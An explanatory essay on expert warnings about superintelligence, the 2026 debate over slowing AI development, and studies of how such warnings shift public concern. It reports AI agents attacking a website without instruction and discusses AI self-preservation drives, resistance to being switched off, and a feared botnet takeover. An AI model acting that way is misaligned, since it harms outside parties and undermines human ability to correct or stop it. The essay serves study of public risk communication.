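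A month later the Future of Life Institute published a statement calling for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there was "strong public buy-in" and broad scientific agreement that it could be done safely. Hinton and Bengio signed it, as did Steve Bannon, a former adviser to President Donald Trump, and Prince Harry. Altman, Amodei and Musk did not, though Altman and Amodei had called reducing the risk of extinction from AI a global priority two years earlier.

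Amodei continued to warn of the danger. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) describes a 38-page essay from January in which he wrote that humanity was about to receive "almost unimaginable power" and doubted that its institutions were mature enough to use it. His proposals were much milder than his language. SiliconANGLE (2026) quotes him as saying "the right place to start is with transparency legislation", which would require AI companies to publish what they learn about the dangers of their models.

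### A resignation and an essay

On 8 September 2026, Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, resigned from Anthropic and said on X that AI developers sincerely believe their technology "could kill us all by the end of the decade". Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all'* reports more than 125 million views for his post. The end of the decade is 2030, the year the Stanford panel had written about.

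Coxon had spent three years at OpenAI and Anthropic working on pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a model. He had been at Anthropic for only four months, and employees there receive their first shares after six, so he left with none. He said this meant he had nothing to gain from raising the company's value. He told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to beat its competitors. When he wrote that neither company was "acting responsibly", he was criticising the race between companies and the safety compromises he expected them to make later.

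Coxon's most famous sentence reports what other people believe, so its value as evidence depends on whether they confirm it, and several did. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on alignment (making AI systems reliably pursue what people want), replied that Coxon was correct. International Business Times' *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits* also quotes him admitting that "we do not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence". According to LBC's *'They're gambling with our lives'* (2026), Samuel Marks, another team leader at Anthropic, backed Coxon in a personal capacity. Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) reports that staff at DeepMind and OpenAI spoke up too. These statements don't establish how common the belief is, because colleagues who disagreed had less reason to post.

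Paul Christiano, a prominent alignment researcher who once worked at OpenAI, went further than Coxon on timing. He sees a "meaningful risk" of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term" (Chivers, 2026, *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*). The Pentagon rejected the extinction warning (Constantin, 2026, *The AI extinction warning that split Silicon Valley*).

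Coxon was more precise in interviews than in his post. According to International Business Times, he told CNN that "right now there's no risk of extinction", because current models could damage infrastructure but not outsmart humanity. He feared a system that improves itself faster than people can supervise it, and said things could be out of control by the end of 2027. He wanted AI companies to coordinate and suggested "a temporary ban on improving model capabilities". His original post included the deadline but not his view that today's models couldn't cause extinction.

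That Saturday, Amodei published his own warning, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), in which he gave two reasons for slowing down. The first was that AI was increasingly helping to build its successors, and this had made progress drastically faster since about the summer. The second was that in July a group of OpenAI's AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on their own, had attacked the website Hugging Face without being instructed to. He thought that within 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable group might take over the internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

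Amodei's statement is more specific than anything Hawking or Musk said in 2014, and people will be able to judge part of it within a year. But if the botnet he described doesn't appear, he could reasonably say that companies had taken precautions, or that he had described only what the agents might be able to do.

Amodei proposed three steps:

1. Each leading AI company gives outside evaluators the same kind of access as its employees, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents. Anthropic committed to this immediately.
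2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with help from governments where competition law gets in the way.
3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

The phrase "pacing the frontier" was also the title of an open letter by AI company employees, which he linked to. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*, he also wanted to restrict China's access to advanced chips so that it could not overtake the United States during a slowdown. The head of an AI company was describing a nearer danger than the 2023 pause letter had, but he asked for less than the letter did and did not call on anyone to stop training models.

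Amodei has commercial reasons both to support and to oppose a slowdown. Slower progress could cost Anthropic revenue, but a coordinated slowdown might protect its position among the leading companies, and Amodei wrote that developers could do the safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* points out that Anthropic had also filed a confidential draft of the documents needed to sell shares to the public.

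### Support from rivals, and a "hoax"

Altman agreed that the industry needed to pace frontier development and promised that OpenAI would also admit outside evaluators. Musk wrote "Dario is right." Outlook India notes that neither had endorsed the whole plan. Its article *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that Musk later said research was unlikely to slow down, though companies could hold back new capabilities from the public. Only two of the three rival companies had promised to admit evaluators, but someone who read only the headlines might have concluded that all three had agreed to slow down.

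Politicians who agree on little else also joined the debate. Interia, a Polish news site, reports that Senator Bernie Sanders urged Trump to agree a pause with China's president, Xi Jinping, and that Bannon agreed such talks were important. But Bannon wanted to begin with sanctions that would deprive China of chips. According to Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, China's state-run Global Times described Amodei's proposal as an attempt to hold back Chinese AI. The Chinese security minister, Chen Yixin, also issued a warning that weekend, but about foreign powers using AI against China.

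Trump answered on Monday 14 September with six social media posts. He said the idea that AI would take over and destroy the world was a hoax, and compared it to the investigation into his links with Russia and to what he called the "Global Warming Scam". RTL Today's *Truth Social posts* (2026) also quotes his claim that the only guardrail AI needs is a "STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT". Trump accused Amodei of pretending to be a "perfect little angel" and asked why AI companies would want regulation that could bankrupt them.

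Trump is not an AI expert, and he did not dispute the technical case. His posts gave his supporters an elite cue. He also had his own interests. The New Republic's *Trump Tries to Push AI Conspiracy in Order to Protect His Agenda* lists his support for Stargate, a $500 billion AI investment project, and purchases of millions of dollars' worth of shares in Nvidia, Microsoft and other technology companies.

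Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House of Representatives, tried to explain the word "hoax" the next day. According to Truthout's *Describing Himself as a “Hoax Buster,” Trump Dismisses Legitimate AI Concerns*, he said Trump meant that "you're not all going to be dead in 10 years". Johnson was denying a prediction that Hubinger had not made. Hubinger had put the chance at more than 10%, which he thought was far too high but which is compatible with thinking that humanity will probably survive.

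On 29 September Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with Amodei, Musk, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Sundar Pichai of Google, Jensen Huang of Nvidia and Greg Brockman of OpenAI. They agreed that each company should have internal safety controls, a team to check those controls, an outside auditor and a board committee to oversee the process. The companies promise in the accord that these steps will give the public "confidence that the technology is operating as intended" (quoted in IANS, *Trump, tech giants sign ‘super intelligence’ accord*).

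That makes the accord a reassurance, even though several signatories had issued warnings that month. It is not legally enforceable, although Trump called it "morally binding", according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*. Business Standard's *US AI accord* adds that the accord sets no common auditor or testing method, so each company could satisfy it differently. None of its four measures limits how fast a company develops AI. Trump could therefore sign it without retracting what he had said about the hoax.

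In November, Amodei (2026) asked for more in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposing legislation that would include speed limits to prevent AI from fully automating its own improvement. He warned of AI's risks but wrote that stopping or pausing AI would be "both infeasible and undesirable", and that with the right choices people could make the risks "very small". The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, replied that Amodei had asserted this without arguing for it, and that even the best safety practices in the industry were "woefully inadequate".

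Evan Greer, director of the digital rights group Fight for the Future, told the public to take AI company leaders seriously about the danger but not to let them write the rules, Truthout reports.

### Who changed position

Hinton said in 2023 that he had once thought AI more capable than people was 30 to 50 years away or more, but no longer did. Amodei already accepted the danger in 2023 but has since changed his mind about slowing down. He now writes that a pause "made little sense" in 2023, because researchers could not have learned much about controlling stronger models from the weak ones available then. He compares trying to do so to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. This reasoning is close to Ng's argument about Mars, and Amodei supports slowing down in 2026 because he thinks it no longer applies.

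Altman and Musk have changed their views less than the headlines suggest. Altman wrote in 2015, the year he co-founded OpenAI, that superhuman AI was "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". Musk has warned of the danger since 2014 and has helped start two companies that develop AI. Both might defend this work by arguing that dangerous AI will come anyway and that they would handle it better than others. Coxon attributes the same reasoning to Anthropic. Ng was unconvinced by the warnings of 2015, and he and LeCun were equally unconvinced by the pause letter in 2023.

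### How divided are the experts?

A public letter shows who agreed to sign it, but not how many refused or never saw it. Surveys of experts better show how far they disagree. For instance, LeCun puts the probability that AI will cause an existential catastrophe, known in slang as "P(doom)", at effectively zero, while the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy puts it at 99%. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, asked 111 people with experience or graduate training in machine learning about the beliefs behind such estimates.

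According to Field, 78% of respondents agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. But 43% agreed that people generally overstate those risks, so at least a fifth must have agreed with both statements. It is reasonable to hold both views, just as an engineer can think newspapers exaggerate the danger of a bridge collapsing and still want bridge designers to worry about it.

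Field found that the answers fell into two clusters. Some respondents saw AI as a controllable tool, without goals of its own, that people can switch off if it misbehaves. Others saw future AI as an uncontrollable agent that will develop drives to preserve itself and gain control. These are the average answers of three groups, from 1 for strong disagreement to 5 for strong agreement:

| Statement | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
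|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic risks from advanced AI are generally overstated | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| We can always turn AIs off if they behave badly | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Existing methods can produce artificial general intelligence | 3.57 | 2.40 | 2.29 |
| Self-preservation drives will emerge in advanced AIs | 3.71 | 3.35 | 3.36 |
| Technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |

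Field defined artificial general intelligence as AI that is better at scientific and technical research than the best human scientists. The groups differ least on whether advanced AI will try to preserve itself. They differ much more on whether people could switch it off anyway, and on whether today's methods will ever produce a system capable enough for it to matter. Both of these questions are partly predictions about technology, so evidence could eventually settle them. Every average for the safety researchers is a multiple of one-seventh, which suggests that only seven of them answered these questions, so their views may not be typical of safety researchers in general.

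Most respondents knew little or nothing about instrumental convergence, a theory behind the warnings. It holds that intelligent agents tend to pursue certain subgoals, such as self-preservation, whatever their main goal is. For example, an AI system whose only aim is to prove theorems would have a reason to avoid being switched off, because it couldn't prove theorems afterwards. According to Field's abstract, 21% "had heard of" the term, but the detailed results show that 21% knew it well or fairly well. Another 63% had never heard of it or had only heard the name, and the rest knew a little. Many seem to have known the idea without the term, since 51% expected self-preservation drives to emerge.

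People who knew these concepts were more worried. Of those familiar with scalable oversight, meaning methods for supervising AI that is more capable than people, 15% thought we could always turn AI off, compared with 41% of the others. Field suggests that some scepticism comes from not knowing the research, but the evidence for this is weak. Familiarity with instrumental convergence accounts for only about 5% of the variation in the view that people overstate the risks (a correlation of −0.23). People who are already worried are also more likely to read about AI safety. Field also gave each respondent one of four short texts to read, three of them warnings about technology, and their opinions hardly changed.

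The disagreement may come partly from habits of thought. Field cites the researcher Jacob Steinhardt, who distinguishes an engineering approach, which starts from problems in existing systems, from a philosophical one, which starts from how extremely advanced systems would behave. Engineers who have spent years getting models to work at all may find it hard to imagine one that resists control, while people who reason about hypothetical superintelligence may overlook practical obstacles to building it. In Field's survey, the most worried respondents knew slightly less about practical machine learning than the rest.

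Only about 10% of the 1,090 people whom Field emailed replied, and most of the safety researchers came from the fellowship programme that funded the study. A larger survey by the research group AI Impacts in 2023 received answers from 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences. The median respondent put the chance that AI would cause human extinction or something similarly bad at 5%, and between 38% and 51% of respondents, depending on the question's wording, put it at 10% or more. About two-thirds thought that good outcomes from superhuman AI were more likely than bad ones, but almost half of them gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 5% chance. Hubinger's estimate is therefore higher than the typical researcher's in 2023, though many researchers shared it. These answers predate the incidents of 2026, which may have changed some minds.

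Many specialists worry about other dangers more than extinction. Mediafax's *De la accidente nucleare la pierderea locurilor de muncă* summarises a *WIRED* feature in which experts each named the danger that concerned them most. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, who used to work on safety at OpenAI, said that people often discuss extinction without quantifiable evidence, and warned against using AI to operate nuclear systems. Steph Guerra, a biologist at the RAND Corporation, worried about people using AI to develop dangerous pathogens. The computer scientist Sayash Kapoor expected AI to give hackers a temporary advantage over defenders, and Bengio warned of power concentrating in a few companies and countries. Most of the experts thought safeguards were not keeping pace with the technology.

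## Do expert warnings raise concern?

People who have just read an article or watched a video about the dangers of advanced AI usually report more concern than they did before. Much of the research comes from organisations that want the public to be more concerned, and several studies have no comparison group.

### One article or one video

The Existential Risk Observatory, a Dutch non-profit that tries to make the public aware of existential risks, ran ten small surveys, which it summarises in *The Effectiveness of AI Existential Risk Communication*. Each survey had 50 American or Dutch participants, who answered some questions, saw one media item, and then answered the questions again. The items included a CNN video about Hawking's warning, a video of Musk's warnings, and articles from Vox, Salon and the Dutch newspaper Trouw.

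Participants listed the three events they thought most likely to cause human extinction within a century. Depending on the item, between 26% and 64% of them (40% on average) ranked AI higher afterwards or named it for the first time. These figures measure changes in ranking, not how many participants thought extinction had become more probable. The observatory asked about probability separately, and the average estimate of the chance that AI would cause extinction rose from 13.5% to 20.3%.

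The list is the weaker of the two measures. Someone who has just watched a video about AI ending the human race will have AI in mind when listing causes of extinction, whether or not they believed the video. The observatory also counted people as unaffected if they moved AI down their lists, so random changes of mind could raise the number counted as affected but never lower it. The average probability avoids this second problem because decreases offset increases.

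Neither measure had a control group, so part of the rise may come from people answering twice or guessing what the researchers hoped to find. Samples of 50 are also too small to rank the items. If every item had worked on exactly 40% of its audience, most of the survey results would still have fallen between 26% and 54%. The item that scored 64% was probably better than average, but the one that scored 26% may just have had an unlucky sample.

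The participants came from Prolific, a website that pays people to answer surveys. A reader of the Existential Risk Observatory's summary warned that Prolific's users are unusually liberal and educated, and that 74% of them had voted for Joe Biden over Donald Trump. Participants with a bachelor's degree responded more strongly than the rest, so the same items might have less effect on the general public.

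In April 2023 the observatory tested seven more items on 350 Americans and added a question about how concerned they were, from 0 to 10. The Existential Risk Observatory's *AI X-risk in the News* gives these results, some of them approximate:

| Item | Rise in average estimate of extinction risk | Rise in average concern |
|---|---|---|
| Time article by Eliezer Yudkowsky | 11 points | 1.3 |
| CNBC | 9 points | 1.3 |
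| CNN | 9 points | 1.5 |
| The Economist | 8 points | 1.5 |
| Fox News video | 8 points | 0.7 |
| Time article by Barten and Yampolskiy | 4 points | 1.3 |
| Fox News article | 4 points | 0.9 |

Every item raised both concern and probability estimates. The two Time articles raised concern equally, but Yudkowsky's raised probability estimates almost three times as much as the other. With 50 people per item, this difference could be chance, or it could be another sign that concern doesn't simply follow perceived probability.

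These items mixed expert opinion with arguments and dramatic detail. In *Effective AI Outreach*, Wilson tested a text that relied mainly on expert opinion. He gave 100 Americans one of four short texts, with 25 readers each. One reported that experts were worried. The others explained how AI systems pursue goals too literally, compared humanity to an eight-year-old dealing with superintelligence, or told a story about gradually losing control of AI. The text about experts left 80% of its readers more concerned, and that survey took only about a minute and a half. The story left 84% more concerned, but its survey took more than four minutes. The differences between the texts were not statistically significant.

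Wilson's percentages are almost certainly too high. He asked people whether the text had changed their concern, instead of measuring their concern before and after they read it, and he offered three answers for "more" but only one for "less". Twenty of the participants were his friends and family, who may well have known that he wants to build a mass movement for AI safety.

### Fear and hope

In *Is fear productive when communicating AI x-risk?*, Johanna Roniger reports a more carefully designed experiment with 1,200 Americans, which she ran for her master's dissertation at Oxford. She randomly assigned them to a control group or to one of three groups that each read a different version of an article. All three versions explained that future AI systems could cause a catastrophe, either because someone misused them or they got out of control. The fearful version covered only the dangers,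 the hopeful one described promising work to reduce them, and the mixed one moved from fear to hope.

The fearful article raised perceived risk the most, followed by the mixed one and then the hopeful one. On a scale from 1 to 7, 9% of those who read the fearful article gave existential risk from AI the highest rating, compared with 2% of the control group. If the four groups were the same size, the 95% confidence interval for that difference runs from about 3 to 11 percentage points. The effect is therefore probably real, but more than 90% of those who read the fearful article still chose a lower rating.

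Roniger also asked whether a federal agency should regulate AI the way the Food and Drug Administration approves medicines. All three articles raised support above the control group's level. Support was highest among readers of the hopeful article, but the differences between the three articles were small enough to be due to chance, so her results don't establish that hope raises support more than fear does.

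These results suggest why the article that alarms people most might not win the most support for regulation. To want regulation, a person has to believe both that there is a danger and that regulation would reduce it. Readers of the hopeful article had more faith in regulation and found their article more credible than readers of the fearful article did. As a hypothetical example, the fearful article might convince one reader that the chance of catastrophe is 20% and that regulation would prevent only a tenth of it, a reduction of 2 points. The hopeful article might convince another reader that the chance is 12% and that regulation would halve it, a reduction of 6 points. The second reader would have more reason to support regulation despite being less worried.

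Political affiliation can also affect perceived risk and support for regulation differently. Roniger remarked that Republicans perceived more risk from AI but supported regulation less. Democrats saw more risk of extinction in ABC's 2026 poll, so her claim about perceived risk may not hold today. Republicans' lower support for regulation is easy to understand, since someone can fear a technology and also distrust federal agencies.

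Support for a six-month pause was more closely tied to fear. The fearful article increased support the most, and people who felt hopeful while reading were less likely to back a pause. Perhaps people see a pause as the obvious response to danger and can support one with less faith in a regulator's competence.

"Hope" here means hope about the safety measures. Optimism about the technology itself may have the opposite effect. In *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025) showed some of their 2,142 American participants a positive account of AI's effect on the environment. The account lowered support for regulation and raised support for subsidies. A speaker may therefore win more votes for a safety law by saying "we know how to make this safer" than by saying "this will be good for us".

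Roniger's explanations are less certain than her main results. She randomly assigned the articles participants read, but not how they felt or how much they believed regulation would work. People who already favour regulation may say it would work because they favour it. She also used only one article for each emotion, so some other difference between the articles could explain the results. Roniger wrote that she had tested too many things without firm hypotheses and asked readers to treat the results with caution.

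### An evening at Harvard

No participants in these studies spent long on the subject. The audience at Harvard in March 2026 heard about an hour of discussion. Nate Soares, who co-wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, spoke for 13 minutes. Greg Kestin of Harvard's physics department then questioned him and raised counterarguments for about 35 minutes, and the audience asked questions for another 13. Soares and Kestin also wrote *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, so Soares helped measure how persuasive he had been.

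The median estimate of the risk rose from 50% to 70%, while the average rose only 6 points. The difference comes from how the survey recorded answers. Attendees chose one of seven ranges, such as 40–60%, and Kestin and Soares treated each answer as the middle of its range. The share of attendees at 40% or above rose only from 57% to 65%, but enough people moved up to push the median into the next range, which raised it by 20 points. Attendees also had to assume that AI companies would proceed largely unimpeded, so their answers are not forecasts of what will happen.

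How much people moved depended on how much they already knew about the arguments:

| Prior familiarity | People | Moved up | Moved down | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

Self-selection explains why the audience's initial estimates were so high compared with the median of 5% that AI researchers gave to a similar question in 2023. It can't explain why the estimates rose, because the same 89 people answered before and after. Dropout might explain the rise. Forty people filled in only the first survey, and if unconvinced people tended to leave early or skip the second one, the 89 would be easier to persuade than the audience as a whole.

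Social pressure could also have raised the estimates, because everyone knew which answer the speaker would prefer. The polling was anonymous, which should have reduced the pressure but not removed it. Social pressure would explain the table only if it affected newcomers more than experts, which is plausible because people who know little about a subject have less reason to stick to their first answer.

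Learning fits the results at least as well. Newcomers had more to learn, and they moved furthest. Their confidence in their answers also rose the most, by 0.8 on a five-point scale, compared with 0.3 for the whole group. All the familiarity groups began with similar estimates, so starting near the top of the scale does not explain why the experts' estimates stayed the same. However, people can learn many arguments from a persuasive speaker and still end up further from the truth, for example if the speaker leaves out a strong objection that experts may know but newcomers don't.

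The familiarity measure is also flawed. Kestin and Soares did not ask people until after the event how much they had known beforehand. People who had just changed their minds might have rated their prior knowledge lower as a result, which would make newcomers look more persuadable than they were.

None of the ten attendees who called themselves experts moved up, while 29 of the other 79 did. Ten is a small group, but the difference is unlikely to be chance. If experts were as likely to move up as the others, the probability that none of the ten would is about 1%. Two of the experts moved down, but that is much weaker evidence of resistance. The short texts in Field's larger survey of specialists also had little effect.

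The organisers could have separated learning from pressure by randomly assigning people to Soares's talk or to an equally confident talk by a sceptic, then questioning both groups a month later. If both talks moved newcomers by 12 points in opposite directions, the Harvard result would show that newcomers are easy to persuade, but it would show little about the strength of Soares's case.

### Which harms make people want to act?

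Campaigners often care more about whether a message makes people act than whether it worries them. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, asked 1,063 Americans about 18 short messages, three on each of six themes. In each of 15 rounds, participants saw four messages and chose the ones they found most and least likely to make them act, for example by signing a petition or contacting their local representative. A theme scored higher the more often people chose its messages as most likely to make them act, and the less often they chose them as least likely.

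Jobs came first and children second. Weapons of mass destruction were in the middle, with mental health and inequality lower. Existential risk came last overall and last or second to last in most demographic groups.

Participants had to rank the messages against each other, so "best" and "worst" are relative to the alternatives on the screen. Someone who would never sign a petition still had to call some of the 18 messages the best. Trippenbach and colleagues did not measure whether a message raised concern or whether anyone acted. Their result is compatible with the Existential Risk Observatory's, because a message about extinction can make people more worried and still motivate them less than one about their jobs.

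Each theme also had only three messages. One message, about an AI therapist that made someone doubt reality, lowered the average score for mental health. Without it, the average was about zero, meaning that people chose the other two messages as best about as often as they chose them as worst.

The authors had a stake in the result. Two of them work for the Seismic Foundation, which tries to mobilise the public on AI, a third for the campaign agency Blue State and a fourth for a think tank. They had already concluded from an earlier Seismic survey that jobs and relationships were the best themes for a campaign, and they call the message test a validation of that view. They also believe the danger of extinction is real, and hope that people who are angry about jobs and chatbots will demand safety tests and audits that also protect against catastrophe.

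Trippenbach and colleagues' explanation for extinction's low score is less convincing than the score itself. They argue that people avoid reminders of death, underestimate exponential growth and engage poorly with dangers they can't relate to their own lives. But the story they consider most powerful, a teenager's suicide after conversations with a chatbot, is also a reminder of death, and internet searches for "AI suicide" rose far above those for "AI extinction" in August 2025. This fits the explanation about personal relevance better than the one about avoiding death. They acknowledge that they have no direct experimental evidence for any of these mechanisms in the case of AI.

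A British experiment supports their finding about extinction but not the one about jobs. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* (2026), an essay by a technology founder who wants campaigners to talk about nearer harms, describes the experiment, which was run by the research group Social Change Lab. The researchers preregistered it by publishing their plan before collecting the data, which makes it harder to pick out flattering results afterwards. They randomly assigned 3,467 British adults to read about different AI harms and measured how willing they were to act. On an index where environmental harm scored 100, jobs scored 58, harm to relationships 38 and extinction 14.

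The 14 is a score on an index, not the percentage of people who would act. More than a quarter of all participants signed a real petition for AI regulation, which is better evidence than a stated intention. Still, extinction ranked last in two tests conducted in different countries with different methods.

The essay also claims that years of extinction warnings have coincided with falling concern. It says the Seismic Foundation found that concern about losing control of AI fell from 67% to 36% in two years. But Trippenbach and colleagues cite the foundation's 2025 report as part of their evidence that this concern has held steady at around 60%. The two accounts can't both be right if they refer to the same question, so neither figure is reliable evidence about the effect of warnings.

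Campaigners may be able to combine current and future AI risks in one message. In Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026), the message that worked best with both conservative and liberal focus groups began with current problems and ended with future catastrophes.

### Why some people reject the warning

The Center for AI Safety's one-sentence statement of 2023 is a useful case, because several pollsters have asked the public about its exact wording. Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, found that 59% of Americans agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, while 26% disagreed. Moss and Sleegers (2023), in *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI*, then asked a new sample to explain their answers. In that sample, 31.2% disagreed. These are the most common reasons they gave, and a person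 could give more than one:

| Reason | Share of those who disagreed |
|---|---|
| Other problems matter more | 36% |
| AI will not cause extinction | 23.4% |
| AI is not a threat yet | 21.6% |
| People will stay in control of AI | 8.8% |
| AI brings benefits | 8.8% |
| AI isn't capable of such harm | 5% |

The most common objection was to the comparison with pandemics and nuclear war. One respondent wrote, "It's not nuclear war bad," and another called it "a little extreme". The signatories presumably chose those examples to convey seriousness, but the comparison gave some readers a reason to disagree. Someone who thinks AI is dangerous, but less so than nuclear war, could reasonably disagree with the statement and still want strict safety rules. Others named climate change, which they saw as a closer threat. Among people who disagreed, 43.3% of younger people and 27.8% of older people said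 that other problems mattered more.

Some respondents thought AI might become dangerous later and took that as reason enough not to act now. One said they couldn't get Siri to take dictation reliably. Another had written a paper in 1984 about AI destroying humanity and noted that everyone was still here 39 years later. A warning about extinction gives these people no reason to act early. They would need to hear why precautions take years to prepare or must be in place before a dangerous system exists.

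Those who trusted in human control tended to think that a program can do only what its programmers tell it to. One admitted they didn't understand why nobody could just switch the computer off. Almost three years later, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face without being told to, which clearly contradicted the first belief but did not settle whether someone could just switch such a system off.

These answers show how people justified their disagreement, which may differ from what caused it. Someone who finds the subject far-fetched may write "climate change matters more" because it sounds more reasonable. Moss and Sleegers also did not test whether answering an objection changes anyone's mind. But their results are a reason not to assume that everyone who disagreed was unworried. More than a third of those who disagreed objected to AI's place among the world's problems, and we can infer little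 from that objection about how dangerous they think AI is.

### What if people knew how many experts agree?

Researchers have tested a simpler message about climate change by telling people that nearly all climate scientists agree humans are causing it. According to the gateway belief model, the theory behind this message, people who hear it raise their estimate of how many scientists agree. That makes them more likely to believe in climate change and worry about it, which in turn makes them more likely to support action. In PsyPost's *New evidence for the gateway misbelief model*, the psychologist Sander van der Linden explains that he calls perceived consensus a "gateway" because the other changes follow from it.

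Researchers disagree about how well the method works. Landrum and Slater describe critics who question the statistics behind the model and researchers who have failed to replicate its results. *Learning from and about scientists* (2024), based on an experiment with 2,545 Americans, reports that people who hear about the consensus learn something about climate change but also revise their opinion of climate scientists. How much the message persuades them therefore depends partly on how credible they find the scientists.

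The nearest equivalent study for AI, *How Scientific Consensus Messaging Promotes Public Support for Socially Good AI* (2026), concerns AI's benefits. It reports two preregistered experiments in which messages about scientific consensus indirectly raised support for AI research. The messages made people think that scientists agreed more, which gave them more favourable beliefs about AI and more hope. People therefore seem to consider scientific agreement when they form a view of AI, at least when that agreement is about its benefits.

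Specialists disagree so widely about AI risk that an experimenter would have trouble writing a consensus message to test. Most of Field's respondents thought technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, but only 3% of the researchers surveyed for RAI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* said their greatest worry was out-of-control AI threatening human existence. The two findings are compatible, since a researcher can take extinction seriously and still worry more about something she thinks is certain to happen. But campaigners and sceptics could each truthfully cite only the finding that suits them, and their readers would get very different ideas of what experts believe. An experiment could measure how much the choice matters by showing each finding to a different group, and could show both to a third group to see whether people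 become more worried, less worried or less sure.

### Do the effects last?

The Existential Risk Observatory did not measure how long its effects lasted, but cited earlier research suggesting that about half of such effects persist. If so, the 6.8-point rise in the average estimate of extinction risk would shrink to about 3.4 points. Roniger's participants said how likely they were to read or talk about AI risk over the next six months, but she did not check whether they did. Nobody questioned the Harvard audience again after that evening.

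The Existential Risk Observatory has repeatedly asked Americans on Prolific to list three possible causes of human extinction. The share who included AI rose from 7% in December 2022 to 12% in April 2023, 15% in April 2024, 24% in December 2025 and 34% in 2026. The observatory calls the method rough and doesn't consider the 34% very meaningful on its own. The rise could come from warnings, the AI products people use or the incidents of 2026. From 2023 to 2026, the share of Americans who told Pew they were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life barely changed. Warnings may therefore have made people think of AI when they think about extinction without making them more worried about AI in general.

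The rise also makes the early studies a poor guide to how a warning would affect people now. When 93% of people had not thought of AI as a cause of extinction, a video about Hawking could introduce them to the idea. Today a third of a similar sample already has it in mind, and the Harvard results suggest that people who know the arguments change their views less.

The best evidence that warnings raise concern comes from Roniger's experiment and the University of Zurich's headline experiments, because both compared randomly assigned groups. They support an immediate increase in concern, which was modest in Roniger's experiment. But neither isolates the expert's effect, which would require changing only the name on the article.

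## Do reassurances lower attention to safety?

People who want more work on AI safety often argue that reassurances make the public and developers neglect precautions. Hardly anyone has tested this with an expert's statement about advanced AI. The case for this effect rests mostly on reasoning, on experiments about AI's benefits, and on episodes from other fields such as food safety. Reassurances also differ in what they claim, and some could be true without giving anyone a reason to relax.

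### Five kinds of reassurance

| Claim | What would make it true | What a listener may add |
|---|---|---|
| The danger is far off | Nobody will build a dangerous system for decades | No work is needed now |
| AI is only a tool | AI systems have no goals of their own, and people can always switch them off | It can't do serious harm |
| Experts have it in hand | Developers have control methods that will work on much more capable systems | Outsiders needn't check |
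| The benefits outweigh the danger | The expected benefits are larger than the expected harms | Reducing the danger means giving up the benefits |
| The worriers aren't serious | The people giving the warning are ignorant or have a hidden motive | The warning is false |

Ng's comparison with overpopulation on Mars was a claim about timing. Russell, in *Many Experts Say We Shouldn’t Worry About Superintelligent AI. They’re Wrong* (2019), replied that the right time to start depends on both when the danger will arrive and how long a solution will take. If astronomers found a large asteroid due to hit Earth in 2069, nobody would wait until 2068 to start working on it. Russell once wrote that there were "probably decades" in which to plan, so he and Ng could have agreed on when the danger would arrive and still disagreed about what to do.

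Sometimes the person giving the reassurance is the one who infers that superintelligence is not a threat because it is far off. In 2016 Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for AI, asked AI researchers when superintelligence would arrive, and 67.5% chose "more than 25 years". He reported the results in MIT Technology Review under the headline *No, the Experts Don’t Think Superintelligent AI is a Threat to Humanity* (2016). But according to Allan Dafoe and Russell, in *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*, he never asked whether it would be a threat. He called 25 years "beyond the foreseeable horizon" and treated that as an answer to the question of threat. Russell had chosen "more than 25 years" in the survey himself, so he was among the experts whom the headline described as seeing no threat.

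Dafoe and Russell also pointed to the philosopher Nick Bostrom's survey of the most cited AI researchers. More than half of respondents gave at least a 15% chance that human-level AI would be bad or extremely bad for humanity. Etzioni apologised for quoting a researcher who had compared Bostrom to Donald Trump, but stood by his own survey.

People who say AI is only a tool often add that we can always switch it off. Russell answers that a superintelligent system would anticipate this and act to prevent it. He compares "just switch it off" to telling someone to beat AlphaGo, the champion Go-playing program, by just putting stones on the right squares. His reply holds only if the system is already more capable than its operators and consistently pursues a goal, and people who call AI a tool usually deny that such a system is coming. Even if they are right, people who mean harm could use AI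 to cause it.

The psychologist Steven Pinker has argued that the "culture of safety in advanced societies" will deal with any serious risk from AI. Russell gives Chernobyl and Fukushima as counterexamples, although Pinker could reply with the safety record of modern airlines. Russell's better point is that a culture of safety consists of people pointing out how things might fail, so its existence can't be a reason for them to stop.

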